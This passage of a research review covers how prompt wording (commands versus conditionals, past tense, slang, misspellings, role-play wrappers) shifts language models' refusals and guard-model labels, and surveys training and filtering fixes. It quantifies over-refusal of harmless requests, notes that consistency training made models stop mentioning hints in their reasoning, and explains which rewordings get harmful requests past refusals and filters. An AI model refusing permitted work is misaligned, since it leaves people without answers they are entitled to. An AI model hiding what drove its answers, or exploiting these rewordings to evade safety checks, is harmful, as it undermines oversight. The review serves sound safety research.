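Wording came last, but its effect wasn't small. Two of the prompts asked for the same judgement and didn't restrict the form of the answer. One began "Given a text, would a" and named the persona, while the other said that the persona "would label this text as" one of two options. In the researchers' logistic regression, the second prompt had a coefficient of −1.64 relative to the first, which means it multiplied the odds of refusal by about 0.19 (e^−1.64). That would lower a refusal rate of 20% to about 5%. By comparison, changing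 the task from sentence logic to offensiveness multiplied the odds by about 64.

Averages over all 16 models also hide large effects in a few of them. Qwen1.5 32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open, compared with 17% overall, and Gemma-2 9B refused 40%, compared with 13% overall. Since open prompts made up about a third of the total, they must have accounted for nearly all of these two models' refusals. The other prompts included an instruction to answer only with a label, and some also included an instruction to pick one. These instructions change what the user asks for as well as the prompt's wording.

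Some replies counted as refusals may have been ordinary answers. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by matching the opening words of each reply against a list that included "No,". Two of the three open prompts could be read as yes-or-no questions, so an ordinary answer that began with "No," would count as a refusal. Those two prompts had the highest refusal rates in the regression, so the method may have exaggerated the effect of wording.

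### Length and sentence structure in hate-speech rewriting

Models learn to associate only some features of a text with refusal. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 27B, to rewrite hateful posts without the toxic language. The task is harmless, but the models refused or added moral advice in about 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

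For each post, the researchers measured the number of tokens and clauses and the depth of the *parse tree*, a diagram of how the parts of a sentence fit inside one another. The tree gets deeper when one clause contains another. On all three measures, the refused posts looked much like the full collections. The models differed slightly. GPT-4o mini and the larger Qwen and Gemma models tended to refuse shorter posts, while Mixtral leaned towards refusing longer ones.

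The content of the posts was a better predictor of refusal. Refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores, and posts about some groups were more likely to be refused. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the false refusals as among all the posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. Swearing seemed to matter less than overall toxicity.

The refused posts weren't consistently shorter or simpler than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that longer or more complex text generally makes models less likely to refuse. But the distributions can look similar even when length has a moderate effect. If half the posts were long, and a model refused 15% of those and 10% of the short ones, it would be one and a half times as likely to refuse a long post. Long posts would still make up only 60% of the refusals, compared with 50% of the collection,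 so the two distributions would largely overlap.

Im and colleagues also compared different posts rather than long and short versions of the same post. If longer posts tended to be less toxic, for instance, that could offset an effect of length. Most of the posts were short, so the result doesn't extend to long documents. The comparison with length-controlled training data suggests that a model trained on refusals of different lengths might also behave differently.

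The study's main limitation for understanding harmful requests is that every prompt opened with the same short command to detoxify the text, and only the quoted post varied. The study therefore provides no evidence about phrasing the request itself as a question, a conditional or a long sentence. Extra clauses can also make the purpose of a harmful request harder to find, but in this study the model always received a plain statement of what the user wanted.

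## Training changes and filters that reduce the effect

### Training on more kinds of wording

If a narrow range of wordings in the safety examples causes the problem, a developer can reword the examples. This takes little effort, because a language model can write the new versions. When Klerings and colleagues reworded the examples for Llama-3.1 8B, harmful answers to requests phrased as conditionals fell sharply, but harmful answers to commands rose. They present the result as evidence about the cause, not as a general fix. They argue that any dataset will have some bias, and that nobody knows the full set of misleading cues.

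The same instructions produced both the training and the test rewrites, so the experiment can't show whether the model would refuse a form missing from its safety examples. The version whose safety examples were all commands gives a partial answer. Its ASR@10 was lower on all seven other forms than that of a model with no safety examples, by 36 points for future-tense questions but by only 5 for conditionals. Refusal seems to spread to some unseen forms much better than to others. A better test would leave each form out of the mixture in turn and measure refusal on it.

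The wording of the ordinary examples matters too. About 73% of the prompts in Tulu-3's fine-tuning data end in a command. If only an eighth of the safety examples were commands after rewording, the odds calculation for spurious cues implies that a command would multiply the odds of refusal by 0.125/0.73, or about 0.17, making refusal less likely. This fits the rise in harmful answers to commands. If conditionals made up an eighth of the safety examples but only 1% of the ordinary ones, a conditional would multiply the odds by 12.5, and the model might start refusing harmless conditionals. The researchers didn't measure false refusals, so it's unclear whether this happened. A developer could guard against both errors by rewording the ordinary examples to match the proportions in the safety examples.

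### Consistency training

*Consistency training* uses pairs of prompts instead of fixed example replies. The model answers a plain version of a request, and training then makes it more likely to give the same reply to an altered version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on several Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If *x′* is the altered prompt and *y* is the model's own reply to the plain one, training minimises

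L = −Σ log P(*y* | *x′*),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The earlier example with invented logits shows what this does to the first token. The model opened its reply with "I" about 86% of the time for the original wording and 33% for the reworded one. If the target reply begins with "I", that token adds −ln 0.33, or about 1.1, to the loss. Raising the probability to 86% would cut this to 0.15.

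The researchers also tried *activation consistency training*, which compares the model's internal activity instead of its replies. It minimises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, averaged over all layers and the tokens that the prompts share at the end.

To make training data, Irpan and colleagues surrounded harmful instructions from HarmBench with role-play and other distracting text. For each model, they kept the 830 to 1,330 cases in which it refused the plain instruction but answered the altered one. The table shows the results on other test sets as percentages.

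| Model and training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistent replies | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistent activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
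| Gemma 3 27B, consistent replies | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, consistent activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Training for consistent replies nearly eliminated Gemini's harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of attacks. The share of harmless prompts that Gemma 3 27B answered fell much less. The figures for harmless prompts are rough because the two sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts. Training for consistent activations usually caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but both models still gave most of their harmful answers on ClearHarm.

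Training for consistent replies may also have reduced Gemini's ability. Afterwards it scored 85.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the model without this training scored 90.3% on the same test in the paper's separate experiments on flattery. Irpan and colleagues don't compare the two figures, and the test settings may have differed.

The training data included no harmless examples. The researchers expect that adding some would reduce false refusals, which is plausible but untested. The replies that the model copied in training may also contribute to false refusals. The paper prints two refusals from Gemini after this training, and both begin "I am programmed to be a safe and". Kim and Kim found that repeated openings increase false refusals.

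These tests added text around a request without changing the request itself. Training for consistent replies should extend easily to grammar, since the same request written as a command and as a conditional can form a pair. Activation training is a worse fit, because the two versions may share no final words. It could then compare only the template tokens after the message, although Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal there.

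A larger difficulty is that the model learns to copy its behaviour on the plain prompt, including its mistakes. Training Gemma-2 2B to treat conditionals as it treats commands would remove its harmful answers to conditionals. But the model refuses harmless commands far more often than harmless conditionals, so if the training carried over perfectly to harmless requests, its false refusals on conditionals would triple. A developer could instead train it to treat harmless commands as it treats harmless conditionals, but would then need to label which requests are harmful, and the method is appealing partly because it needs few labels.

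### Altered prompts that training left out

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, rather than refusal. They trained two models to ignore one kind of hint towards a wrong answer, then tested whether the models also resisted five other kinds. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the new hints better on average. GPT-OSS 20B showed no clear improvement, mainly because it became more susceptible to the only kind of hint that spanned several messages.

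The training also made both models less likely to mention a hint in their written reasoning when the hint still changed their answer. This happens because the model learns to copy an entire reply that doesn't mention the hint. If the same happened with refusals, a developer reading the reasoning would find it harder to notice that wording had affected the decision.

Imran and colleagues' alternative compares only how often the model does something. For refusals, let *p* be the refusal rate for one wording and *p*₀ the rate for a reference wording. A reply to the first wording would earn a reward of

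−(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*),

where *T* is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 70% of the time as a conditional and 95% of the time as a command. A refusal of the conditional earns 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, and an answer earns 0.25 × (−0.7), or −0.175. Training therefore pushes the refusal rate for the conditional towards 95%, without dictating what the refusal says.

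On the new hints, this method did as well as standard consistency training for Llama and better for GPT-OSS, and it mostly preserved the models' mentions of the hints. It used only 64 questions but required generating 16,384 replies, 128 for each of two versions of every question. The method can also pull several wordings towards their average rate without using one as the reference, but this would be a poor choice for harmful requests because it would lower the refusal rate for the safest wording.

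### Training against a model that rewrites requests

A fixed set of rewordings contains only the ones its designers thought of. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train a second model to find others. This "attacker" model rewrites requests, and the chatbot, or "defender", replies. Training alternates between the two, improving one while the other stays fixed.

The attacker was first trained on SORRY-Bench's 20 kinds of rewrite, which include questions, slang, dialect and misspellings, and then on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, graded the replies. The defender earned points for harmless replies and for refusing only when the original request was harmful. The attacker earned points whenever the defender lost them.

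To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained simpler versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows percentages.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Defender alone, on requests without rewriting | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Defender against a fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
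| Defender and attacker together | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

Training on plain requests alone prevented more harmful answers than the full method did, but the resulting model refused half of the harmless prompts that were worded like attacks. It had apparently learned to treat that style as a reason to refuse. Training against the attacker mainly improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when both had unusual wording.

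The full method had worse side effects on Qwen2.5-14B. Its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but it answered 88.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 93.6%. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 38.1% to 33.7%. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred its replies to GPT-4 Turbo's 31.0% of the time, down from 38.1% before training.

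Qwen3Guard graded answers in both training and the main tests, so the models may have learned to produce answers that Qwen3Guard in particular rates well. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B were smaller but still clear. Harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. They also fell under all five automated attack methods tested, though the rate under the most successful one was still 54.7%, down from 75.0%. In long conversations with an automated attacker, the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer fell from 94.9% to 85.4%.

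Wen and colleagues also prove that a defender at equilibrium always replies safely, where "safe" means whatever the reward model accepts. This follows almost immediately from the proof's assumptions that every prompt has a safe reply and that the defender gives its best possible reply to each one. Real training only approximates this equilibrium, and has little effect on kinds of prompt that the attacker never finds.

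The reward also doesn't require the attacker to preserve a request's meaning, which is another weakness for studying wording. If the attacker softens a harmful request into a harmless one, the defender still loses points for answering, which could teach it to refuse harmless requests. The main results don't separate misspellings, slang and grammar from other rewrites either, so the method's effect on each is unclear. The researchers acknowledge that training two models takes extra computing.

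### Reasoning about written rules

A model might depend less on wording if it compared each request with a written rule before replying, because the rule describes what the user wants to do. In *deliberative alignment*, a method from 2024, developers train a model on examples of reasoning that applies such rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, argue that this training can teach a model to associate recalling a rule with refusing. They keep 107 rules, in 21 categories, in a separate document and let the model decide whether to look one up.

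The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages. The averages each cover five test sets.

| Version | Safe replies to harmful prompts, average | False refusals, average | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9 | 5.1 | 15.1 | 3.2 |
| With a short safety reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| With rule lookup, no extra training | 96.6 | 22.7 | 71.7 | 11.6 |
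| Trained on examples of lookup | 97.2 | 15.0 | 43.8 | 12.4 |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Access to the rules made the model much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The final version was much safer than the original model, with small increases in false refusals, of 0.5 to 2.4 points, on four of the five test sets, including XSTest. Its average false-refusal rate was lower than the original model's, but only because of OR-Bench, which also supplied the harmless prompts for training. The claim that false refusals fell overall is therefore much weaker than the claim that safety improved.

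STAR-1, the training method that greatly increased false refusals in Fu and colleagues' tests, raised the average for this model from 5.1% to 18.9%.

During reinforcement learning, the models tended to look up rules too often. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the rarer behaviour in each group of replies to the same prompt. In the simplest version of their formula, if six of eight replies used a lookup, each of those six would get a weight of 0.67 and each of the other two a weight of 2, so both behaviours would have the same total influence on training.

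The test sets include disguised requests, but the researchers didn't compare matched grammatical forms. Qwen3Guard again served as both a source of rewards and the judge. A lookup also gives the model more text to process before it can reply.

### Safety rules at an earlier stage

Developers could also teach safety before post-training. Klerings and colleagues suggest this might help refusal generalise, because pretraining covers far more varied language than post-training does. One work they cite is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026). Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training, and a spec, or specification, is a document that describes how a model should behave.

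They didn't test this idea, and a model could learn a rule from varied text but still link refusal to commands during later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* offers some indirect support, since it found that safety text late in pretraining helped a model keep its refusals through preference tuning. But that result doesn't show whether wording affects those refusals. Changing an earlier stage also means repeating the stages that follow, so repairing an existing model this way takes a lot of compute.

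### Rewriting the prompt first

A company could rewrite each prompt in a standard form before judging it, without changing the chatbot. *If someone wanted to get red wine out of cotton, how would they do it?* would become *Tell me how to get red wine out of cotton*, and *redwine stane* would become *red wine stain*. The chatbot or a guard model would then receive wording closer to its safety examples. If the company used the standard version only for the safety check, the chatbot would still reply to the original message.

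Rewriting can lose information. A question about how people did something in the past might become a request for instructions, and the check could then block a history student's question. The rewriter may also soften a harmful request, as some of Zhou and colleagues' automatic rewrites did, so that the check lets it through. For dialect speakers, rewriting is fairer than flagging their language, but only if the rewriter understands the dialect. As with consistency training, the model also keeps the errors it makes on the standard form, such as Gemma-2 2B's false refusals of commands.

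Imran and colleagues point out that an irrelevant cue is hard to remove when it's spread across a whole text. A rewriter can correct a misspelling, but the writer's choice of topic and details may also give clues to their education or background. Rewriting would also require an extra pass through a language model for each message.

*SmoothLLM*, an older defence, changes prompts in almost the opposite way. It makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and bases its reply on the majority outcome. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered harmful answers to plain requests from 25.6% to 19.4%, but raised them from 47.8% to 62.2% under one automated attack. Altering the prompt can therefore make a model less safe, although this result is weak evidence about careful correction of grammar or spelling.

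### Guard models and paraphrases

Wording also affects whether a guard model that reads prompts blocks a harmful request. Past-tense questions, for example, got through the filter in front of OpenAI's first reasoning models far more often than direct requests did.

Screening the reply depends less on the user's wording, because usable instructions for a fraud have to describe the fraud whether the user asked with a command or a conditional. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of commands and 20% of conditionals, and a reply filter catches 80% of harmful answers in either case. Harmful answers then reach the user for 0.4% of commands and 4% of conditionals. The filter has cut the difference from 18 percentage points to 3.6, but conditionals are still ten times as likely to succeed.

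The filter might not catch the same share in both cases, because the wording of a prompt can affect the style of the reply. For example, a question in slang may get an answer in slang. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether guard models give a reply the same label when it is reworded. They used two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which score a reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but classed "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as unsafe, with a score of 0.41.

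The researchers had a language model paraphrase each reply several times and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard's label. This happened for 36–75% of the replies that the guard had first scored as clearly unsafe, depending on the guard, and for less than 1% of those it had scored as clearly safe. A change from unsafe to safe is more dangerous because it could let a harmful reply through. But the clearly unsafe group was probably small, judging by rates such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

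Some of the changed labels may also have been correct, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the original meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for similar meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only 6.5% of the pairs that met the standard. One published pair matches "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second allows authorised visitors.

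Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give every paraphrase of a reply a similar score. Using the average score as the target made the guards drift towards labelling everything safe. They got better results with a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target moves towards the lower scores. On ordinary paraphrases, this second target cut the average rate of label changes by 45–81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of replies with human labels, rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six guards. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. After training, both ShieldGemma models were right only about 49% of the time, no better than random guessing.

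The researchers also tested styles that weren't in the training data, including legal language, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. The table shows the percentage of replies whose label changed in at least one restyled version.

| Guard model | Clearly unsafe, before training | Clearly unsafe, after | Clearly safe, before training | Clearly safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 58.3 | 37.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
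| Llama Guard 1B | 84.9 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 | 16.7 | 49.4 | 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvement carries over to new styles, which is true for unsafe replies. But three of the six guards became more likely to label a safe reply unsafe when its style changed. This would block more answers for users who prefer an unusual style.

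They also report that *temperature scaling*, a simple adjustment to a guard's confidence, cut label changes among ShieldGemma's borderline replies from 50% to 3%. This drop comes only from changing which replies count as borderline. The adjustment can't move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so it leaves every label the same.

Reply filters add delay as well as computing costs, because the service has to check text before showing it. Companies that sell them, such as Unit 42's parent company, have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of chatbots' own training. Their advice to use filters may still be sound, but the best evidence would be an independent test that measures, for each kind of wording, how many harmful replies a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

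### What developers publish about current models

Developers' own reports mostly give overall results. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and one of the lowest false-refusal rates among recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones, so the trade-off persists in some areas. Sonnet 5 also did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 in tests where someone else writes the start of the model's reply, a weakness related to shallow safety alignment.

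In one of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic gives results under separate headings for harmful requests in single messages, harmful requests in conversations, and harmless requests. The headings don't divide the results by wording, language or prompt length.

A high overall rate of harmless replies can hide a serious weakness in handling an uncommon wording. Suppose 95% of a developer's harmful test prompts are commands, which get a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the other 5% are conditionals, which get a harmful answer 20% of the time. The overall rate of harmless replies would still be 98.9%. High overall scores on Claude models are therefore compatible with either a large effect of grammar or none.

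Outside researchers can test the public versions, but they can't easily tell what causes a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two configurations, and the one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal there may not come from the model's own training. Results can also differ between products. Safety instructions on claude.ai made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without them, so testing wording through that interface might overstate the risk on the website.
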